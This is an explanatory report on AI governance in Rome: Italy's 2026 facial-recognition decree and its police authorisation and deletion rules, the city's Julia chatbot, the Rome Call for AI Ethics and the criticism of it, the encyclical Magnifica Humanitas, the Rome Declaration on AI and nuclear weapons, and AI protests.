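In Opinion 531 of 14 July, the Garante approved the draft with conditions. The most important concerned deleting data that police collect without authorisation.

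At the end of July a European Commission spokesperson said that the EU AI Act prohibits facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces. Magenta (2026), in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*, presented this as Brussels telling Italy to stop. The spokesperson's statement was correct as a general rule, but it left out the exceptions the Italian draft relied on. The prime minister's office replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law.

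The governing coalition was also divided. Meloni's party, Fratelli d'Italia, argued for a week with its smaller partner, Forza Italia, before they compromised, according to Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026). The cabinet gave its final approval on 4 August.

The compromise kept the basic system and added safeguards. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) reported that the changes mainly concerned the collection of biometric data in public places. According to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), there would be no permanent biometric archives, and police would have to delete images after seven days.

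While the cabinet was reviewing the text, Il Sole 24 Ore reported that, under a change to Article 10, an officer can start an after-the-event search without authorisation but has to ask a prosecutor for it within 24 hours. The EU AI Act allows 48 hours.

### What Article 8 allows

Article 8 covers live recognition for prevention and for finding people. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* describes the version that the cabinet approved in August:

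1. A police chief, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri (Italy's military police) or of the Guardia di Finanza, or the head of a central police service makes the request. No mayor can do so.
2. The purpose has to be the prevention of a specific threat, or a search for missing people or for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation.
3. The public prosecutor in the district capital decides. The authorisation has to define the area and the people police are looking for.
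4. It covers a specific event or the time strictly necessary, up to 15 days. The prosecutor can extend it by another 15 days, with reasons.
5. Police may compare faces only with a database they have created for that purpose.
6. If they lack authorisation or break the conditions, they have to shut the system down at once, delete the data and make no use of the results.

These rules address much of the Garante's 2021 criticism of SARI Real Time. Police can no longer claim a general power to scan a square, and they have to say whom they are looking for. But the rules do not change how the technology works, so the software will still process the face of everyone who walks through the area.

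Some press accounts describe an additional check by a judge. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026), for example, reported that both a prosecutor and a judge would review requests, while Il Sole 24 Ore mentioned only the prosecutor for Article 8. The judge's role most likely comes from a separate part of the decree, which changes the code of criminal procedure and covers investigations of crimes that have already happened.

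The difference matters because the EU AI Act requires authorisation from a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, and ministers cannot give them orders. But in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to approve police access to the data. Italy then gave that decision to judges. Article 8 is easier to defend because it concerns prevention, and Italian prosecutors already authorise preventive wiretaps. Still, a person arrested after a live match could reasonably argue in court that the prosecutor was not independent enough to authorise the system's use.

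The July draft is also weak on urgent cases. Police could start live facial recognition after telling the prosecutor's office orally and send the request within 24 hours, according to Libero 24x7's *Riconoscimento facciale e IA, il governo accelera e si accende lo scontro*. The EU act permits this in justified emergencies, but much then depends on what happens to the data if the prosecutor refuses.

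### The exception for "another legal basis"

The August text required police to delete everything they had collected without authorisation, "without prejudice to data lawfully obtained on another legal basis". It referred only to Legislative Decree 51 of 2018, the general law on police data, and did not list the other legal bases.

The Garante had warned in Opinion 531 that a generic exception would substantially weaken the protections of the 2018 decree. It made its approval conditional on a law that defined when police could keep the data, but the government did not add such a definition to the August text.

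On a fairly innocent reading, the clause covers cases such as police connecting facial recognition software to a station camera that was already recording lawfully. If the prosecutor refused authorisation, the police would have to delete the templates and matches, but the station could keep its ordinary footage. The preamble to the EU AI Act makes a similar exception for material that police acquired lawfully under another law, so the government did not invent the idea.

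That exception, however, covers only the input, such as the original video, not the recognition results, while the Italian clause refers to "data" in general. A police force could try to argue that its broad duty to prevent crime is another legal basis, and keep far more than the footage. The Garante was right to ask for a definition, and the government could have avoided the problem with a sentence limiting the exception to recordings that existed independently of the live system.

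The decree was still unpublished on 10 September, reportedly in part because of the dispute over this clause. It then appeared in Italy's official journal as Legislative Decree 160 of 2026. Its new rules have applied since 30 September and allow live identification if the judicial authority authorises it, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). It is unclear whether the published text keeps the exception as it was worded in August.

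It is also unclear whether police have used their new power. Only the legal permission is certain to have begun on 30 September, although *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) described the change as a deployment. The EU AI Act requires police to notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority each time they use real-time facial recognition. In Italy the Garante now fills both roles for police AI, so it should know how often police use the system, even if the public learns only annual totals.

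### Julia and the city's other systems

Roma Capitale's best-known AI system, a virtual assistant called Julia, is far less intrusive. The city launched it on 7 March 2025, during the Jubilee year. Visitors and residents can ask it about transport, events and sights, online or through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It runs on models from OpenAI, whose fine the Court of Rome later annulled. The city has since released versions 2.0 and 2.5. The total amount it has paid for the system is unclear.

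Few rules on public sector AI constrain Julia much, because it gives information and does not decide anything. Users have to know it is a machine, and the GDPR applies to whatever they type, which may include their health or immigration status if they ask about city services.

The more practical risk is that Julia gives wrong answers. Wrong museum hours can waste a tourist's afternoon, and a resident given the wrong deadline for a tax or a permit may have to pay a penalty. In 2024 journalists at The Markup tested New York City's official chatbot and found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips. No comparable test, error rate or independent evaluation of Julia appears to be public, and usage figures would not show whether its answers were right. The city could test Julia cheaply by asking it a few hundred real questions in several languages, having staff check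 the answers, and repeating the test with each new version.

The city also runs the Roma Data Platform, which combines city data to help officials plan and manage services. It is unclear how much of the platform uses AI, and no evaluation appears to be public either. The privacy risk depends mostly on how detailed the data is. Hourly counts of passengers at a station reveal little about anyone, while records of individual journeys can identify people even without their names. If the city relies on anonymisation, it will have to show that the method works, which Trento could not do.

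## The Rome Call and public campaigns on AI

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a voluntary pledge, so no authority can fine a company for breaking it. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican institute, launched it in 2020 with Microsoft and IBM among the first signatories. Leaders of many religions have signed since. There is little evidence that the Call has changed any company's conduct. Other campaigns in Rome, which mostly address governments, have no legal force either.

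### How the Call began

The Academy mainly studies bioethics. Its views have shaped Church positions on stem cell research, gene editing and cloning, according to *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020). Its best-known voice on AI is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest and former engineer who teaches at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome.

Benanti said in an interview with Tews (2025), in *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that large US technology companies and the Vatican first made contact in 2016 or 2017. In 2019, he said, Pope Francis received some technology leaders in a private audience. One of them took out a highlighted copy of a speech by Francis on young people and digital technology, told him that the companies were scared too, and suggested doing something together. Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then the Academy's president, traced the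 partnership to his friendships with heads of the companies, according to The Next Web's *Vatican’s AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020). In both accounts, the companies were partners from the beginning, which helps explain why the text contains nothing they would have found hard to sign.

Five people signed on 28 February 2020:

- Paglia, for the Academy;
- Brad Smith, president of Microsoft;
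- John Kelly III, executive vice president of IBM;
- Qu Dongyu, director-general of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), a United Nations agency with its headquarters in Rome;
- Paola Pisano, Italy's minister of innovation.

Kahn also counted David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, among the signatories. The organisers' press release, *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (RenAIssance Foundation, 2022), is the better source on this point and lists him only as taking part in the ceremony. Francis did not sign either, but Paglia read out a speech the pope had prepared.

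Pisano signed as a member of a government that left office a year later. Her signature did not go through parliament and created no duties in Italian law.

Benanti said the organisers chose "Rome Call" over "Vatican Call" because they wanted a text that people of any faith or none could accept. They held the ceremony on Italian soil, on Via della Conciliazione, the avenue that leads to St Peter's.

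### The three areas and six principles

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is a few pages long and covers three areas, including ethics and education. On ethics, it states that AI should serve every human being and the environment, must never exploit people, and must not leave anyone unaware that they are dealing with a machine. On education, signatories support new school curricula that combine the humanities with science and technology. They also want older people to keep access to offline services, and people with disabilities to benefit from AI in learning and work.

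The "rights" area comes closest to law. It includes a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn an algorithm's purpose and the logic behind its decisions. It also supports new regulation of technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

The six principles follow. *The call*, on the website of the organisers, the RenAIssance Foundation, gives a shorter version of each, which does not always match the longer one.

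| Principle | 2020 text, in plain terms | Website version | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must "in principle" be explainable | Everyone must be able to understand them | How detailed an explanation has to be |
| Inclusion | Developers must consider everyone's needs, so that all can benefit | AI must not discriminate against anyone | What to do when needs conflict |
| Responsibility | People who design or deploy AI must act responsibly and openly | Someone must always answer for what a machine does | Whether that is the developer or the user |
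| Impartiality | Do not create bias or act on it | The same | Which measure of fairness to use |
| Reliability | AI must work reliably | The same | How few errors are few enough |
| Security and privacy | AI must be secure and respect users' privacy | The same | What protects people who are not users |

The 2020 text and the website differ greatly on transparency. Kahn pointed out that the 2020 text did not specify who should be able to understand an algorithm, and that some of the most effective algorithms are very hard for anyone to interpret. The website specifies "all", a standard that no large language model meets. A company that signed a text with the words "in principle" can reasonably say that it never agreed to that standard.

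Impartiality is difficult because different kinds of fairness can conflict. A bank that scores loan applicants from two groups might want a given score to mean the same risk of default in both. It might also want borrowers who repay to have the same average score in both groups, and borrowers who default to have the same average score in both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that no scoring system can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups default at the same rate. A developer therefore has to choose between kinds of fairness, and the Call gives no guidance on the choice.

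The privacy principle is also narrower than the GDPR. It protects "users", while much of the Garante's case against OpenAI concerned people whose data the company had collected from the web and who might never have used ChatGPT.

### Algorethics

The organisers call their approach "algorethics", a blend of "algorithm" and "ethics". In the 2020 text it means "ethics by design", or considering ethics from the start of an algorithm's development. A company can do this with ordinary methods, such as risk reviews and tests for bias, and keep records to prove it.

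Benanti has also used the word for the much more ambitious goal of putting human values in a form that machines can compute. He argued in Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab's *Father Paolo Benanti Explores Rome Call for AI Ethics* that a machine that can refuse someone a bank loan has to understand those values as well as execute code. This goal is close to what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which nobody has solved. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on the systems that recommend videos and products, found that turning the Call's principles into concrete design methods is a significant challenge. It cited evidence that what people want from AI varies considerably between societies.

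### Who has signed since

Francis set up the RenAIssance Foundation on 12 April 2021 to spread the Call and placed it at the Academy. Its name is a pun on AI and the Renaissance.

On 10 January 2023, Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Rome Call at the Vatican. Francis told them that nobody should entrust a decision about a person's life and future to an algorithm (L'Osservatore Romano, *The life and future of a human being*, 2023). The network equipment maker Cisco signed on 24 April 2024. Six days later Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury and leader of the world's Anglicans, signed at the Academy's headquarters.

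The largest ceremony took place on 9 and 10 July 2024 in Hiroshima, which the organisers chose because an atomic bomb had destroyed it. The Pontifical Academy for Life's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) lists eleven world religions and sixteen new signatories. Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís took part, according to the USCCB's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*. Benanti presented an addendum on generative AI, which had barely reached the public when the first signatories met in 2020.

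A year later Benanti put the number of religions at Hiroshima at 21, but the organisers' count was made at the time and is more likely to be right. He also argued that the six principles can unite a majority of humanity because the religions that signed represent most people alive. That claim is too strong, because Hinduism and Buddhism have no central authority that could sign for all their followers, and a religious leader's signature does not show that the followers have heard of the Call.

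Two more US companies joined in 2025, the chip designer Qualcomm on 13 June and the business software company Salesforce on 27 October. The signatories the foundation has added in 2026 include the Roya Institute for Global Justice and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, a Shia Muslim organisation, both listed on 29 January. The Academy also signed a cooperation agreement with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on 16 November.

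The most important non-signatories are among the companies that build the leading AI models. Kahn noted in 2020 that Google, Amazon and Facebook had not signed, and they are not known to have signed since. OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have signed either, nor is any company the Garante has blocked or fined over its chatbot.

### What a signature requires

The RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* sets out the conditions for joining. An organisation must not have adopted policies incompatible with the principles. It must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, promote them in its field, publicise the Call and report on what it has done. In return, it gets a place in a network and a mention on the website.

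The duty to report is the most useful of these conditions, but it has no deadline or set format, and the reports need not be published. The conditions don't include audits, penalties or a procedure for expelling signatories, and no signatory is known to have been removed. It is unclear whether the conditions apply to organisations that signed in 2020, when the sponsors expressed only a "desire to work together".

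Consumer law can give a voluntary pledge some legal force. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company that advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks it can be found to have misled consumers. In Italy, the competition authority, also in Rome, could bring such a case. But the directive covers only commitments that are firm and verifiable. A promise to publish the error rate of every product would meet that standard, but "AI systems must be able to work reliably" probably would not.

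### Whether signatories have changed

At the Call's first anniversary, Microsoft said it had joined the Academy to honour the six principles, and the FAO said it was fully committed to them (FAO published both statements). IBM reaffirmed its signature in 2024. These commitments do not show what any company did differently after signing.

The Rome Call may not have required Microsoft to do anything new. The company had had six AI principles of its own since 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These correspond almost one for one to the six in the Call.

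In June 2020, less than four months after the ceremony, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it. These decisions are the best candidates for real changes resulting from the Call, but their timing fits the protests over the police killing of George Floyd much better. Amazon, which had not signed the Call, paused police use of its own facial recognition software the same week.

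In 2020 Kahn raised the harder question of whether IBM and Microsoft would police what customers did with AI on their cloud servers. Neither company had said, and Microsoft had just won a large contract with the US military. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for an Israeli military unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on its servers. Smith, who had signed the Call for Microsoft, justified the decision by citing the company's terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The newspaper's reporting and Microsoft's enforceable contract terms are enough to explain the decision without the Call.

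Influence of this kind is hard to detect, and an engineer or manager may have won an argument by citing the Call. But after more than six years, the organisers would have good reason to publicise a clear example if they had one, and no independent evaluation appears to exist.

### The charge of ethics-washing

Critics almost immediately accused the Call of "ethics-washing", in which a company adopts principles to improve its reputation or avoid regulation. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, said that technology companies needed binding, detailed policies, according to Axios' *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI* (2020). Her institute wanted companies to open their technology to outside researchers and to protect whistleblowers. The Next Web objected that the signatories had proposed no mechanism for regulation and no limits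 on high-risk technologies such as facial recognition.

Mittelstadt (2019) made the general argument before the Call, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. The paper counted at least 84 public and private statements of AI principles and compared them with medical ethics, which they resemble. Medicine has a shared aim, long-established professional norms, tested ways of applying its principles, and legal and professional accountability, so a doctor who betrays a patient can lose the right to practise. AI developers lack equivalents of these, and Mittelstadt therefore warned that agreement on principles may hide deep political disagreement.

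The Academy replied to Axios that the Call was a "first step toward awareness and engagement". Paglia said at the signing that joining would have costs for companies. Benanti has since described the Call as a cultural movement that will have succeeded when nobody needs it any more. When Salesforce joined, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, who now heads the Academy, said the point was to put ethics into practice, not just state abstract principles (Pontifical Academy for Life's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025)).

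The critics were partly unfair about regulation. The signatories did endorse new rules, including for facial recognition, and the EU passed its AI Act four years later regardless of what companies had pledged. But the Call doesn't deserve credit for the act either. For example, an EU expert group's 2019 guidelines already included the rule that people must know when they are talking to a machine.

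The critics have the better case on enforcement. Calling the Rome Call a "first step" was a fair answer in 2020, when the alternative was often no commitment at all, but it is less convincing now that the organisers have had years to do more. The foundation could publish each company's concrete commitments and reports side by side, which would take little effort and let outsiders check them.

### Magnifica Humanitas

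Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, gave AI a much more prominent place in Catholic teaching. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on AI, on 15 May 2026. An encyclical is a papal letter on Church doctrine that has religious authority for Catholics but no force in Italian law. Leo chose the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the conditions of factory workers.

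According to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), Leo said at the presentation on 25 May that AI needs to be "disarmed", meaning freed from uses that serve domination, exclusion and death. He compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament, and spoke of autonomous weapons and algorithms that block people's access to healthcare or jobs. He said the Church had no technical answers. Unlike the Call, the encyclical did not need any company's agreement, which gave Leo more freedom to criticise.

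The economist Daron Acemoglu welcomed the encyclical, but in *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI* (2026) he called for a move from moral exhortation to policy, including antitrust enforcement, rules on autonomous weapons and public investment in AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

The Italian government quickly associated itself with the encyclical. When the cabinet approved its draft AI decrees on 10 June, its press release, reproduced in ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 177 del 10 giugno* (2026), described their human-centred approach as in objective harmony with *Magnifica Humanitas*. Decode39's *Italy ties AI rulebook to Pope Leo XIV’s human-centered vision* went further, reporting that the government was grounding its framework in the encyclical. That is unlikely, because the decrees implement Law 132, which the government sent to parliament a year before Leo became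 pope.

The comparison is fair for some of the decrees, such as the ban on dismissing workers by algorithm alone. But the same package let police use live facial recognition, which the Holy See is not known to have endorsed. The government already had its policy, and the encyclical gave it respected language to describe that policy.

### The Rome Declaration

Leo's call to disarm AI had a more direct effect on the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, a meeting of Nobel laureates, scientists, former heads of state and religious leaders that July. Dumont (2026) reports in *From Castel Gandolfo to Campidoglio* that more than 200 people attended. On 16 July they adopted the Rome Declaration in the council chamber of Rome's City Hall.

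Bartonitschek reported in *Rom* that they demanded binding rules for AI and wanted decisions about war and nuclear weapons reserved for humans. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, who runs the diocese of Rome for the pope, said at the ceremony that no machine should make decisions on which humanity's survival depends (Kathpress' *"Römische Friedenserklärung" zu KI und Atomwaffen unterzeichnet*). The organisers have since opened the declaration for signature online.

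The declaration is essentially a petition. Companies that sign the Rome Call make promises about their own products, but most people who signed the declaration control no weapons. Its success depends on governments elsewhere, and the use of City Hall does not commit Roma Capitale to anything. The demand about nuclear weapons is at least realistic, since the US and Chinese presidents affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use them, although they did not sign a treaty.

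### Protests

There is little record of street protests about AI in Rome. PauseAI, an activist group that fears advanced AI could threaten humanity, has protested in the city, according to Karmactive's *PauseAI protests erupt globally calling for halt on advanced AI development*. The protest was probably part of the group's international action on 13 May 2024, but its exact date, location and turnout are unclear. Protesters in 14 cities that day demanded a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and wanted ministers to discuss this at a summit in Seoul, according to DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024). Developers have since released many stronger models.

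Even the group's largest events are small. PauseAI (2026) described a London march of just over 300 people that February as the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. There is no known later protest in Rome about the dangers of advanced AI.

Facial recognition has produced more sustained campaigning in Italy, because opponents had a specific decree to fight and a government that could change it. Some of them protested in the streets in 2026, though it is unclear whether they did so in Rome. Their main written demand, to delete the article on stadiums and large events, failed. The government added safeguards in August after an argument inside the coalition, so it is hard to tell how much the campaigners contributed.
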